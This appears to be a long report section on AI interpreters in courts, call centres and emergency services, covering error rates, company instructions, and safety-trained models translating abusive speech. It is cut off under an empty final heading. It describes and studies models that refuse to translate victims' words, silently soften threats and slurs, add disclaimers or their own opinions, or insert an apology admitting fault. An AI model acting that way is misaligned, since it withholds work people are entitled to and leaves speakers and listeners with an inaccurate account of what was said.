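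Suppose police use an AI interpreter to request 10,000 searches, and it garbles the question in 5% of them, or 500. If police find drugs in a tenth of those 500 cars, and a tenth of the drivers with drugs challenge the search, courts will hear five cases. If the interpreter instead garbles 1% of the questions, or 100, police will find drugs in ten of those cars at the same rate. If half of those ten drivers challenge the search, courts will again hear five cases, although the error rate is a fifth as high.

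Estimates from people who work on asylum claims have a similar problem. Koren told Context that one translator thought machine translation had caused problems in 40% of his Afghan cases. People may well send that translator cases that have already gone wrong, so his figure is a good reason to investigate but not an error rate for asylum claims in general.

Human interpreters also make serious mistakes in court. UNSW Sydney's *Lost in translation? Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI* (2026) describes a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, in which a human interpreter made more than 200 errors while interpreting for an Arabic-speaking witness. The trial continued only after a second interpreter had reviewed the evidence and the transcripts had been corrected. Such corrections are possible only if the court can go back to the witness's original words.

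Controlled tests could compare people and software on the same testimony. In *AI, technology and the spoken word*, Braun and Singureanu (2026) presented a study of machine interpreting in court at an event in April. Among the studies already described, the closest evidence is Ding's test on an unscripted political interview, where the best system outperformed only three of 26 human interpreters on one excerpt and six on the other. But Ding marked systems down for carrying hesitations over into Chinese, so a system that left them out would score higher even though it would be a worse interpreter for a courtroom.

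A test of interpreting in legal settings would have to score manner separately from content, so that "I saw someone. It may have been Daniel" loses marks for omitting the speaker's false start. The test should include frightened speakers, interruptions and requests for consent, and bilingual lawyers should judge whether each change the interpreter makes could affect a ruling. Also testing the relatives and bilingual officers who often interpret for police would show whether an AI interpreter is better than what people get now.

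## Whom does the interpreter serve in customer-service and emergency calls?

When a customer disputes a bill through an AI interpreter, the company has usually chosen the system and written its instructions. The company and the customer may want different things from the interpreter, unlike a doctor and a patient, who mostly want the same thing.

### Translated calls to companies

Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company, is building a support line where customers speak the language they find easiest and a model translates for them. OpenAI, which supplies the model, says shorter delays and better fluency can make such calls feel more natural, but gives no error rate. Vodafone is also bringing live translation into its European call centers, according to TelcoTitans' *Vodafone infuses AI live translation into European call centres*.

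Phone companies are starting to build translation into the network, so that it works on any phone without an app. *Vodafone UK and Ericsson trial network level mobile AI language translation* (Jackson, 2026) describes a September trial in which engineers from Vodafone and the equipment maker Ericsson held conversations in English, Spanish, Italian, French and German. They used a test network, according to *Vodafone trials AI-enabled voice services with Ericsson* (Le Maistre, 2026). Neither article gives accuracy figures. Vodafone doesn't intend the service to replace specialist services and hasn't said when customers might get it.

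In the United States, T-Mobile is testing a similar service in more than 80 languages, which customers turn on during a call by entering \*87\*. T-Mobile doesn't support it on calls to customer service centers, including its own, to 911, or to the 988 suicide and crisis line. On those calls, people can't use it to choose their own interpreter and mostly depend on whatever interpreter the other side provides.

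Callers may learn that software is translating. Deutsche Telekom's call assistant, which can translate ordinary phone calls, requires customers to opt in and notifies everyone on the call. OpenAI requires developers to tell users that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. But callers who know that software is translating still don't know what the company has told it to do.

### One complaint under two briefs

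As Haznitrama and Oh's tests showed, a written brief can change a language model's renditions considerably. A company could write one that suits its brand, its staff or its targets for the length of a call. Imagine that a Spanish-speaking customer tells an English-speaking agent:

"Es la tercera vez que llamo. Me han cobrado ochenta euros por una línea que cancelé en marzo. Devuélvanme el dinero antes del viernes o los denuncio ante Consumo."

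A neutral brief might read, "Render everything the speaker says in the speaker's own tone," while a courtesy brief might read, "Keep the conversation polite and constructive." The table shows invented renditions under each brief.

| Part of the complaint | Neutral brief | Courtesy brief |
|---|---|---|
| History | "This is the third time I've called." | "I've been in touch about this before." |
| Charge | "You charged me eighty euros for a line I canceled in March." | "I noticed an eighty-euro charge for a line I canceled in March." |
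| Demand | "Give me my money back before Friday" | "I'd be grateful for a refund when you're able to arrange it." |
| Threat | "or I'll report you to the consumer protection office." | "I hope we can sort this out together." |

Under the courtesy brief, the interpreter keeps the amount and the month, so a check of names and numbers would find no error, but it drops the deadline and the threat. The agent thinks the customer is patient and puts her refund in the ordinary queue. The customer believes she has given a clear warning, and on Friday she reports the company. If the company saved only the English, its records will contain no mention of the deadline.

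An instruction to keep renditions short can do similar damage in the other direction. Suppose the company has given that instruction and the agent says, "I can't refund this, but you can appeal within 14 days." The customer might hear only "No podemos devolverle el dinero" (We can't give you the money back). She doesn't learn that she can appeal, and the company keeps the eighty euros. Nobody has lied to her, and the agent thinks she knows her options.

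This argument is about incentives and isn't evidence that any company has written such a brief. OpenAI advertises control over tone for GPT-Realtime-2, a separate model that talks to customers itself and can sound calm or sympathetic on request. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe such control for GPT-Realtime-Translate. But a company that builds a cascade around a general language model could use either brief above.

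Companies also have reasons to want faithful interpreting. An agent who doesn't hear a threat to involve a regulator can't pass it to a manager, and a customer who doesn't understand the answer will call again. Some customers might prefer a politer version of what they said in anger, although that should be their choice. Human interpreters face a similar conflict, since a hospital or court often pays them. Their professional rules still require them to interpret everything, but an AI interpreter has no such duty unless the deployer writes it into the brief.

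### Software that calms an angry voice

SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications group, sells software that makes aggressive callers sound calmer to its clients' operators. It developed the software under the name "Emotion Canceling" (SoftBank, 2024) and launched it commercially as SoftVoice on February 2, 2026. The software analyzes features of the caller's voice, such as pitch and intensity, and softens the tone before the operator hears it, without translating or changing the words.

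The case for SoftVoice is that call center workers need protection. Abuse by customers is common enough in Japan to have its own name, *kasuhara*, and companies must protect employees from it starting in October 2026, a date set by the labor ministry. SoftBank (2026) reports that SoftVoice lowered an index of perceived anger by more than 30% in its tests, without measurably worsening call quality or the time operators needed. One of its developers calls it a "psychological shield." SoftBank argues that because the words reach the operator unchanged, the software doesn't censor complaints.

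These figures come from SoftBank itself, which reports how much less angry callers sounded but not whether operators became worse at recognizing urgent calls. Fear, like anger, can make a voice louder and higher. A man shouting that his mother's emergency alarm has stopped working may sound much like a man shouting about a late delivery, and an operator who hears both in a calm voice has one less reason to help the first man quickly. Researchers could test this by playing operators urgent and merely angry calls, with and without SoftVoice, and counting how many urgent ones they miss.

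An operator who speaks the caller's language can still notice the word "emergency," but in a translated call the operator relies on the interpreter for the words as well. If a company told the interpreter to be courteous and also made the voice calmer, the operator could hear no sign of the caller's threat or anger.

SoftVoice can also play automated warnings when a caller is abusive or a call lasts too long. Translated calls take longer because each side waits for the interpreter. A company that used the same time limit for everyone would therefore warn some customers because they needed translation. Staff could get much of the same protection if the operator could switch the calming effect on and off and the screen showed when it was active.

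### Emergency calls

A caller and an emergency dispatcher both want to get the right help to the right address. The caller's tone matters because it helps the dispatcher judge how urgent the call is. Language Assist, made by the speech software company Sanas, is part of a platform for 911 centers called Omni911. It detects the caller's language and translates both sides of the conversation. Sanas says it also preserves the caller's voice and emotion, which is the opposite of what SoftBank does.

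The main argument for these tools is speed. According to unnamed research cited in Speech Technology's *Overcoming the 911 Language Barrier with Speech Automation*, it could take about 2.5 minutes from the start of a call to get a caller, dispatcher and human interpreter talking together. Motorola Solutions (2026), which launched a competing tool called Interpreter Agent in June, says that waiting for translation can delay the response by more than 70 seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the wait, and both come from promotional material, but even 70 seconds is a long time if someone has stopped breathing.

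Some of the claims go too far. *Mavenir Adds Sanas Real-Time Speech AI to Its MAVcore Voice AI Portfolio*, a press release published by AAP, promises dispatchers "no interpreter and no delay." But no system can reliably translate a German sentence that ends in "nicht" ("not") before that word is spoken. Speech Technology more plausibly claims that there is no delay in connecting the interpreter. None of these announcements gives an error rate, or evidence that a frightened caller still sounds frightened in English.

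Cost is unlikely to limit use of the tools. The startup DeskOfficer offers 911 centers free translation in more than 70 languages, according to Government Technology. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centers are using, testing or considering AI of some kind, though not necessarily for translation. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought AI should start with routine tasks, and they counted translation as one. Some calls may be routine, such as a question about a lost dog, but 911 centers also need to translate instructions for resuscitation, which is not a routine task.

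New Orleans divided the work between software and interpreters more cautiously in 2023. Its 911 center began showing call takers a live translation of what callers said, so that they could find out the location and type of emergency immediately. Call takers still brought a certified interpreter onto the line to ask further questions and give instructions, according to the Orleans Parish Communication District (2023). The center therefore used software when it would otherwise have had to wait for an interpreter, and kept a person for instructions that could kill someone if misunderstood. Newer tools such as Interpreter Agent translate in both directions, so a center could leave the interpreter out. The New Orleans center itself listed lower spending on human interpreters as a benefit.

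### What emergency centers found when they tested translation

The European Emergency Number Association arranged for emergency centers to try AI tools in 2024. *AI Special Project Final Report* (Gizikis and Lonergan, 2024) includes evaluations by centers in Czechia and Andalusia of a translation tool from the company Cestel. The Czech center made about 70 simulated calls in several languages, and the Andalusian center made ten in one day, six of which involved translation.

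The Czech center rated translation from Spanish and Portuguese into English highly but translation from English into Portuguese poorly, so a call taker might understand a caller well without realizing that the replies were badly translated. The transcripts sometimes had sentences in the wrong order or sentences that nobody had said, particularly when people spoke fast, as callers in an emergency often do.

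The tool also failed to recognize Czech questions that differ from statements only in intonation. "Dýchá?" means "Is he breathing?" and "Dýchá" means "He's breathing." A caller who heard "He's breathing" might take it as reassurance from the dispatcher instead of checking.

In Andalusia, the translations were too literal, and the tool had trouble with emergency vocabulary. Street noise delayed it so much that fluid conversation became impossible. The Czech center noticed no such effect, perhaps because it created the noise differently. Cestel warned of another problem when callers switch languages mid-call, for example by trying a few words of the local language. The centers didn't test the tool's automatic language detection, although this feature is a main selling point of the newer American products.

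Neither center thought the translation was ready for real calls. These are the opinions of a few users about one tool from 2024, and Gizikis and Lonergan don't report its error rate. Current models probably do better. But the tests found failures that might not show up in a vendor's average accuracy score, and any center could repeat the tests with a current system in an afternoon.

For a small number of vital questions, the older method of translating them in advance may be safer. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Translation Technologies for Emergency Response Communication*, from 2019, compared Google Translate with QuickSpeak, an app containing fixed, pre-translated questions. Emergency crews and people with limited English clearly preferred the fixed questions, although they also wanted the flexibility of open-ended translation. The study covered crews at the scene rather than dispatchers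 on the phone, but a dispatch center could still have experts check "Is he breathing?" once in 50 languages and leave the AI interpreter to handle the less predictable answers.

### Callers who don't know that a machine is translating

An emergency center may know little about the translation system it has bought. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a service that translates text messages to and from 55 languages for an Ohio city's 911 center. Court and Downing visited the center with two colleagues in September 2025 to try the service. The vendor had given the staff no evaluation data, and nobody was checking the translations afterward or measuring whether the service achieved its aim of faster responses.

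Two of the visitors tried texting in their native languages, and both ran into trouble. The system was designed for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it had difficulty with dialect words and spellings. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The visitor who tested it wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. An informal test of one service can't establish an error rate, but it shows that people could fail to get through in a language on the official list.

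The city already had human interpreters for voice calls and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024 (0.6%), while 6.4% of residents over the age of five speak English "less than very well." Some of these residents can manage a call in English, and others may have a relative call for them or not call at all. An AI interpreter that connected immediately could help the last group, if it worked in their languages. But a local news report said people could now text instead of relying on interpreters, which could steer callers away from the better service. The center's staff prefer voice calls even in English, because they can hear distress and background noise.

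That preference conflicts with another recommendation from Europe. The Andalusian center wanted noise reduction to speed up the translation, and both SoftVoice and the Vodafone trial include it. But in an emergency, the noise may be a smoke alarm or a man shouting in the next room. A center could avoid the conflict by sending the cleaned sound to the AI interpreter and the original to the dispatcher.

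In the Ohio service, the dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation, but usually can't read the original. The person texting doesn't see the translation or which language the system has detected, and isn't told that a machine is translating. Court and colleagues point out that callers are more likely to know some English than dispatchers are to know the caller's language. The service therefore hides the translation from the person more likely to notice a mistake.

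## Do language models soften, censor or refuse what speakers say?

An AI interpreter can make an angry or frightened speaker sound milder even if no company has told it to. Developers train language models to avoid offensive and dangerous content, and that training can also affect translations. Suppose a woman tells a police officer in Spanish, "Me dijo: 'Te voy a matar, hija de puta'" (He told me, "I'm going to kill you, you bitch"). The table shows four invented translations that the officer might hear instead.

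| Behavior | What the officer hears |
|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Silent omission | "He told me, 'I'm going to kill you.'" |
| Milder wording | "He told me he was going to hurt me, and he insulted me." |
| Drift toward a neutral style | "He stated that he intended to kill me." |

The omission removes an insult that a prosecutor might need to show a pattern of abuse. The milder wording turns a death threat into a threat of injury. The neutral version keeps the threat but sounds like a police report, so the officer may wonder why she is so calm.

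Even a refusal, which should be the easiest of these to notice, may mislead the officer. He hears it in the same synthetic voice that has been speaking for the woman, so he may think that she is refusing to cooperate. Software can make a similar mistake. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety filter whose developers used language models to translate harmful text. One model refused in Swahili, and a program that searched for English refusal phrases accepted the refusal as a translation.

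### Safety training, filters and likely words

Some refusals come from the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, often with people's ratings of its replies, to decline dangerous requests and avoid slurs. During this training, violent or hateful words often appear in requests that the model should decline. When the model is used as an interpreter, a victim may say the same words, and the model may refuse to translate them. The training can also make slurs less likely in any context, so the model may replace a speaker's slur with a milder synonym.

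Other refusals come from a content filter, a separate program that scores the text going into or out of the model and blocks, rather than rewords, anything above a threshold. The application then gets an empty reply or an error, or the session ends. If the filter checks the output, the same sentence may be blocked in one target language but not in another.

Language models may drift toward a neutral style even without safety training. A program that picks likely words will tend to pick ordinary ones, because few people phrase a given message in the rudest or most deferential way possible.

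### How often models refuse to translate

The clearest evidence that training causes refusals comes from *Translate, then Detect* (2025). The researchers, most of them at Meta, wanted to translate posts in 17 languages into English so that an English classifier could find the abusive ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, refused to translate some of the posts. When the researchers trained a copy of the model on ordinary translation examples, refusals fell in every language. People checked a sample of the texts that the original model had apparently refused, and the retrained copy had translated all of them.

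The same check showed that refusals are hard to count automatically. The researchers used another model to detect them and counted only cases it rated more than 95% likely to be refusals. Human checkers agreed with every sampled case in Thai and German, but with only 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic. An automatic count could therefore exaggerate refusals in some languages, although these samples could be as small as ten cases.

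Telling a model to keep offensive language may make it refuse more often. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, tested models on four collections of posts from social media and discussion forums. When simply told to translate, Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 3% of the posts in any collection. When given detailed style instructions, including one to keep profanity, it refused up to 8%. The rate stayed at or below 4% for posts about football and for a collection whose creators had removed explicit content. Nishimwe and colleagues suspect that the profanity instruction caused the extra refusals, but they added it together with 11 others and didn't isolate its effect. A deployer who tells a model to translate insults exactly should check whether the instruction makes it refuse more often.

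Refusals can also depend on the direction of translation. For *MultiSlav* (2025), Kot, Koszowski and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 translate 997 general-interest sentences among English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene, in all 20 directions. GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty replies and PaLM-2 returned 23, all involving subjects such as drugs, explosives, killings, sex or racial stereotypes. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech. An emergency dispatcher might well need that sentence translated. Google Translate skipped none of the controversial sentences, and its overall quality was close to that of the two language models.

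Refusals were also rare in *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025), which asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase English sentences containing slang, slurs and obscenities. The model refused directly in only 232 of 70,041 cases. The table compares these rates, although the texts and tasks differed.

| Model | Task | Refused or returned empty |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | Translating general sentences | 0.12% |
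| GPT-3.5 | Translating general sentences | 0.55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Paraphrasing slang, slurs and obscenities | 0.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translating online posts, plain instruction | Up to 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translating online posts, instructions to keep profanity and style | Up to 8% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and their developers have since replaced them, so the figures for GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 are now mainly of historical interest. The Llama results may still matter to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers to protect privacy.

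*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gave nine leading models 1,357 pieces of harmful information in ten categories and had them use it in innocent-looking tasks such as translation. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the pieces when asked to translate them. The researchers treat this as a safety failure. A lawyer who needed a seized document translated would worry more about the other 49%, which could include refusals and cleaned-up versions as well as translations that weren't harmful. Few patients or witnesses recite dangerous information, so the test doesn't show how often the same models would refuse to interpret for them.

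Witnesses do quote hate speech, however. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text so that it was no longer offensive. The models refused more often when the text was more toxic, and when it attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. If translation follows the same pattern, an AI interpreter would be most likely to refuse to translate for victims of the worst abuse. But translating is a different task from rewriting, and a model may be more willing to pass on a slur as a quotation.

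None of these studies tested a live speech product, so there is no published refusal rate for the interpreters that companies released in 2026.

### Milder words without a warning

A low refusal rate doesn't mean that the words get through. Ten English-speaking language experts rated a sample of GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases and the original sentences for Ferrara and colleagues, without knowing which were which. The scale had four levels: 1 for formal or polite, 2 for informal, 3 for derogatory and 4 for taboo. The shift for a group of sentences is:

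shift = average level of the paraphrases − average level of the originals

Taboo sentences moved down by 1.7 levels on average, and derogatory ones by 0.87. In one case, the model replaced an anti-gay slur with "individual." The researchers had asked only for a paraphrase.

The experiment probably overstates how much models would soften speech in translation. A model has to change a sentence's words to paraphrase it, and an insult may have no equally offensive synonym. A sentence at the top of the scale also can't move up, so any disagreement between raters makes it appear to move down. The same effect at the bottom of the scale may explain why polite sentences moved up by 0.16. But a shift of 1.7 levels is far too large to come from rater disagreement alone.

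Nishimwe and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, also tended to soften profanity when translating. A French speaker complained of "un réveil casse couille," which a human translator rendered as "a pain in the ass of a wake-up." Gemma wrote "a rough awakening." When instructed to keep profanity, it wrote "a shitty wake-up." With this instruction, COMET, the automatic quality score, rose by only 0.3 points out of 100, which the researchers consider too small to matter. A deployer who checked only that score couldn't tell whether the model was softening profanity.

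The loss is more serious when the strong word describes a risk. Nishimwe and colleagues give an example of censorship in which "killed myself" becomes "harmed myself" in a joke about a boring football game. The change is harmless there, but in a clinic, a patient who says she has thought about killing herself needs a different response from one who says she has thought about hurting herself.

A model can also add its own opinion. In *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, describes language models that refused to translate mainstream articles or changed their tone. Its example is a Russian government statement about removing "Nazis" from Ukraine, to which a model might add a sentence calling the statement false. The added sentence may be true, but a reader would take it for part of the statement. GDELT is an experienced user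 of these models, but it doesn't name them or report how often this happens.

Researchers know less about softening than about refusals, partly because softening is harder to judge. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) uses three language models to label four faults in translations of criminal-court text: refusing, adding a disclaimer, moralizing, and "sanitizing" (deliberately leaving out or softening explicit details). Agreement among the three models was 0.98 for refusals in translation and 0.80 for disclaimers, where 1 is perfect. The researchers used these two faults as their main measures and set aside moralizing and sanitizing, although sanitizing is the fault a court would find hardest to notice.

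Automatic checks for softening can also reject accurate translations. *HaloGuard 1.0* used a language model to reject translations that softened harmful text. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a separate check and human reviewers had found accurate.

### Drift toward a neutral style

Some translations lose the speaker's tone even though no single word is wrong. For *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) trained a program for each language to score politeness from 0 to 1, based on ratings by native speakers. In English, "This has already been debated to death" scores 0.024, while "Oh I believe this was already debated!" scores 0.465. A translation that turned the first sentence into the second would keep the main claim but lose the irritation.

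The researchers compared messages written by native speakers with messages translated from English and found that politeness varied less in the translations. The standard deviation of the politeness scores was 0.23 for native Spanish and 0.17 for translations into Spanish. For Chinese the figures were 0.20 and 0.13, and for Japanese 0.20 and 0.09. Very rude and very polite messages appeared in the native writing but rarely in the translations.

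Part of this difference may come from the method. The native and translated messages had different authors, and the English writers may have been less extreme to begin with. The scoring programs had a typical error of about 0.16, which is large compared with the differences they were measuring, and they may give middling scores to translated text because it is unfamiliar. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the figures are not reliable enough to predict how much of a speaker's anger an interpreter would lose.

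A second measurement avoids the problem of different authors. Havaldar and colleagues calculated how closely the style scores of the original messages matched those of their translations, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Google Translate did best, averaging 0.58 across politeness, formality and intimacy. Meta's NLLB, a dedicated translation model without a chatbot's safety training, was among the worst, so safety training can't be the only cause of lost style.

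Telling the model to preserve the style raised the average match for politeness from 0.53 with a plain request to 0.60. The match reached 0.70 when the researchers used a method that looks up five messages by native speakers in a similar style and adds them to the instructions as examples. A reference-free version of COMET scored all three approaches about the same (0.78, 0.78 and 0.77), so it did not detect the improvement. The models included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now out of date, and newer ones may do better.

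A model can also shift a speaker's tone toward its version of politeness in the listener's culture. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel had GPT-4.5 translate into Japanese five fictional work emails from an American employee to a supervisor. None of the English emails used an apology to introduce a difficult point. The Japanese versions contained two such apologies when the instruction was simply to translate, three when it described the reader, and two when it also explained Japanese business etiquette.

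An apology like this may be just a polite convention, but GPT-4.5 also added a claim about who was to blame. In one email, the employee asks for two more days because a colleague's data is out of date. She apologizes for the inconvenience but doesn't say that she did anything wrong. Under the etiquette instructions, the Japanese version mentions "my failure to check properly." In a conversation about a road accident or a late insurance claim, the other side could treat a phrase like that as an admission of fault.

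Fifty native Japanese speakers rated the tone of the emails on a scale from 1 to 7. The plain translations averaged 5.52 and the etiquette versions 5.83. The raters never saw the English, so they couldn't judge whether the emails matched what the employee had said. A company that chose its interpreter by listeners' ratings could therefore choose one that adds apologies even when the speaker did nothing wrong.

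Some speakers may also get worse translations because of their views. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Lerner and Yvon compared how well three small models translated European Parliament speeches among 21 languages. They ranked eight party groups by translation quality within each of 420 language pairs, then combined the rankings. Speeches from the large mainstream groups, on the left and the right, ranked higher overall than those from outsider parties. This could be political bias, but outsiders may also use less conventional language, which is harder to translate. The rankings are based on overall quality, so they don't show that the models toned the speeches down.

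### Evidence that models stay faithful, and the opposite error

*ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on translation problems in six languages where ethical approaches to translation conflict, such as staying faithful to the source and serving some other value. Current models mostly chose faithful representation by default, which counts against the idea that language models routinely censor speakers. When the researchers specified a different approach, some models followed it better than others.

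However, the result doesn't rule out softening. Even a translation intended to be faithful can use "rough" where the speaker said something obscene. Asscher and colleagues also stress that the models' ethical stances are hard for both people and programs to evaluate.

*Omnilingual MT* provides a different kind of evidence, about added toxicity. This is the opposite of softening: the translation is more offensive than the source. The researchers scored both texts with a toxicity classifier, adjusted for its bias toward particular languages, and calculated:

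added toxicity = toxicity score of the translation − toxicity score of the source

They flagged a translation if this difference was unusually high for the language pair and the classifier gave the translation more than a 20% chance of being toxic. Across 207 languages, the highest rate of flagged translations was 1.10%, for NLLB translating into English. Gemma 3 27B's rate into English was 0.25%, and all four systems stayed below 0.1% when translating out of English.

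The researchers' test shows that the systems rarely turn harmless speech into abuse. They conclude more broadly that the systems reliably preserve how toxic the source is, but all the source sentences were harmless, so the test could not detect whether a system deletes insults.

Added toxicity may be more common when the speaker uses strong language and the model tries to keep it. Nishimwe and colleagues report that Gemma 2 sometimes invented swear words when instructed to preserve profanity. In one English post, the writer told people not to "fuck with" America. Gemma first translated this into German as not to disturb America, which was too mild. When instructed to preserve profanity, it translated the obscenity literally. A human translator had used ordinary German for "don't mess with," which was closer to the writer's meaning than either of Gemma's versions.

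A word that is harmless in one country can also be offensive in another. In Spain, *coger* is an everyday verb meaning "take" or "catch", but in Mexico it is a vulgar word for having sex. If a doctor tells a Mexican patient which bus to take and the interpreter uses *coger*, the patient may be shocked or amused, and the doctor won't know why. A test that doesn't distinguish between varieties of Spanish could easily miss this error.

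### When a filter ends the conversation

OpenAI uses classifiers to detect violations of its harmful-content rules in live sessions, and it can halt a session when they flag one. Developers can add their own restrictions. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't give a false-alarm rate or explain whether the classifiers treat translation differently from other uses.

An abuse victim repeating a threat, or a patient describing how she planned to harm herself, might use many of the same words as someone making a threat or asking for instructions. A classifier that confused them could cut off the victim or the patient mid-sentence. This is an inference from how such filters work, not a reported incident, and OpenAI's classifiers may handle testimony and medical disclosures well.

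A shelter or a psychiatric clinic would learn very little from an average false-alarm rate. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 5,000 of which include descriptions of violence, and its classifier wrongly halts 2% of those 5,000 and no others. It would halt 100 conversations, or one in 10,000 overall, but in a shelter where every conversation includes descriptions of violence, it would halt one in 50.

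A halted session has one advantage over a softened rendition, because both people know that something has gone wrong. If a human interpreter is available by phone, the interruption may last only a few minutes. In a rural clinic at night, it could end the consultation. The patient may think that the doctor hung up on her, and she may not be willing to start her account again. A deployer that works with such patients should ask the vendor what each person sees or hears when a session stops, and have a human interpreter ready before the conversation begins.

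### Should an interpreter repeat abuse?

The argument for repeating everything is that the words belong to the speaker, who usually can't tell whether the interpreter has changed them, and that the listener may need them too. A nurse needs to hear a patient's threat to know to move away from him, and a judge needs to hear a defendant's exact insult to decide what it meant. The US standards for health care interpreters call for interpreting rude remarks too. Similarly, the instructions for all four of the collections that Nishimwe and colleagues studied required human translators to carry open profanity into the target language.

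An interpreter can repeat everything a speaker says without translating it literally. *Joder* literally means "fuck", but people in Spain often say it when they miss a bus. A literal translation could make a mildly annoyed patient sound aggressive. The interpreter should choose words that sound about as strong to the listener as the original would to a native speaker.

The main argument for moderation is that translation can do harm. The March 2026 study of harmful content in harmless tasks cites a code of ethics from the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters. The code requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on weapon production. The study also mentions prosecutions over the translation of extremist content. If a person should refuse to translate bomb-making instructions, it is hard to see why software should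 translate them for anyone who asks.

This is a good argument for a narrow limit on dangerous technical information. It doesn't extend to insults, threats or accounts of abuse, where the harm often comes from not understanding what someone said. A person who refuses also does so openly and can explain why, so the client can look for help elsewhere, which they can't do when a model softens the words without telling them.

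Another argument for softening is that listeners may not want to hear racist abuse in a clear synthetic voice, and companies have a duty to protect their staff. But the system can let listeners choose what they hear without changing the record. For example, a nurse's screen could show "The speaker used a racist insult" and let her decide whether to see the exact words. She would know immediately that the patient was hostile, which a polite rendition would hide.

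The most difficult cases arise when speech recognition cannot distinguish a slur from a similar-sounding harmless word. Repeating the slur could start a fight over something the speaker never said, but leaving it out could hide real abuse. A human interpreter would ask the speaker to repeat himself, and an AI interpreter should do the same instead of choosing the more polite version.

Deployers can reduce softening with better instructions and examples. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method for translating Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, that is meant to keep offensive expressions intact and has people help check the results. It also notes that context-dependent abuse is hard to detect and may still disappear. The checkers should therefore include native speakers who know how people insult and threaten one another.

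If the interpreter still won't translate something, it should tell both people in their own languages: "This is the interpreter. I have not translated the last sentence because of its content." The woman in the police station would then know that the officer hadn't heard the threat, and the officer would know that she hadn't refused to answer.

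## How much do accuracy and safety behaviour depend on the language?

A hospital that tests an AI interpreter successfully in Spanish and then turns on all its other languages would know little about how well it works in most of them. Models learn to translate from existing text and recordings, and some languages have far more of both than others. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little of this material, however many people speak it.

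### Errors in translated hospital instructions

The most detailed comparisons between languages use written text. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated the instructions, divided into 148 short sections, into four languages. Other professionals, who weren't told which version came from the software, looked for errors that could delay or impair a patient's care or cause harm. In the researchers' examples of such errors, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry," and a feeding tube became a test tube.

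The table shows the share of sections with at least one error of this kind.

| Language | Software | Professional translators | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 27 |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 32 |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 79 |

The same person always scored both versions of an instruction, but different people scored each language, and some may have been stricter than others. The gap between versions within a language is therefore more reliable than a comparison between two languages. The software also uses neural machine translation, not a language model. The hospital's staff preferred it in a small trial, partly because they feared a language model would hallucinate.

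Language models show a similar pattern, but with smaller gaps. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, tested GPT-4 and Google Translate on instructions from emergency departments. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. Kokorelias and colleagues report that in Russian, GPT-4 accurately translated about 89% and Google Translate about 80%, and that up to 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. They attribute the Russian results to doctors' long and unusual sentences rather than to a shortage of Russian text. But doctors wrote the English source text for all three languages, so difficult sentences can't be the whole explanation.

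The two studies seem to disagree about Chinese, but they counted different things. A section in the Seattle study had about 30 to 80 words. If a section has four sentences, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that the whole section is right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

About a third of the sections would then contain an error, even though 90% of the sentences were accurate. The rest of the difference could come from the software, the texts or the graders.

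The amount of training material in a language doesn't fully predict how well a model translates it. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) had linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rate translations of 20 texts on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional ones. But in Bengali, which researchers usually class as low-resource, it matched the professionals, scoring 3.6 to their 3.5. That result covers only translation into Bengali, and systems in the KAIST study did much worse when translating from Bengali than into it.

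### Have newer models closed the gap?

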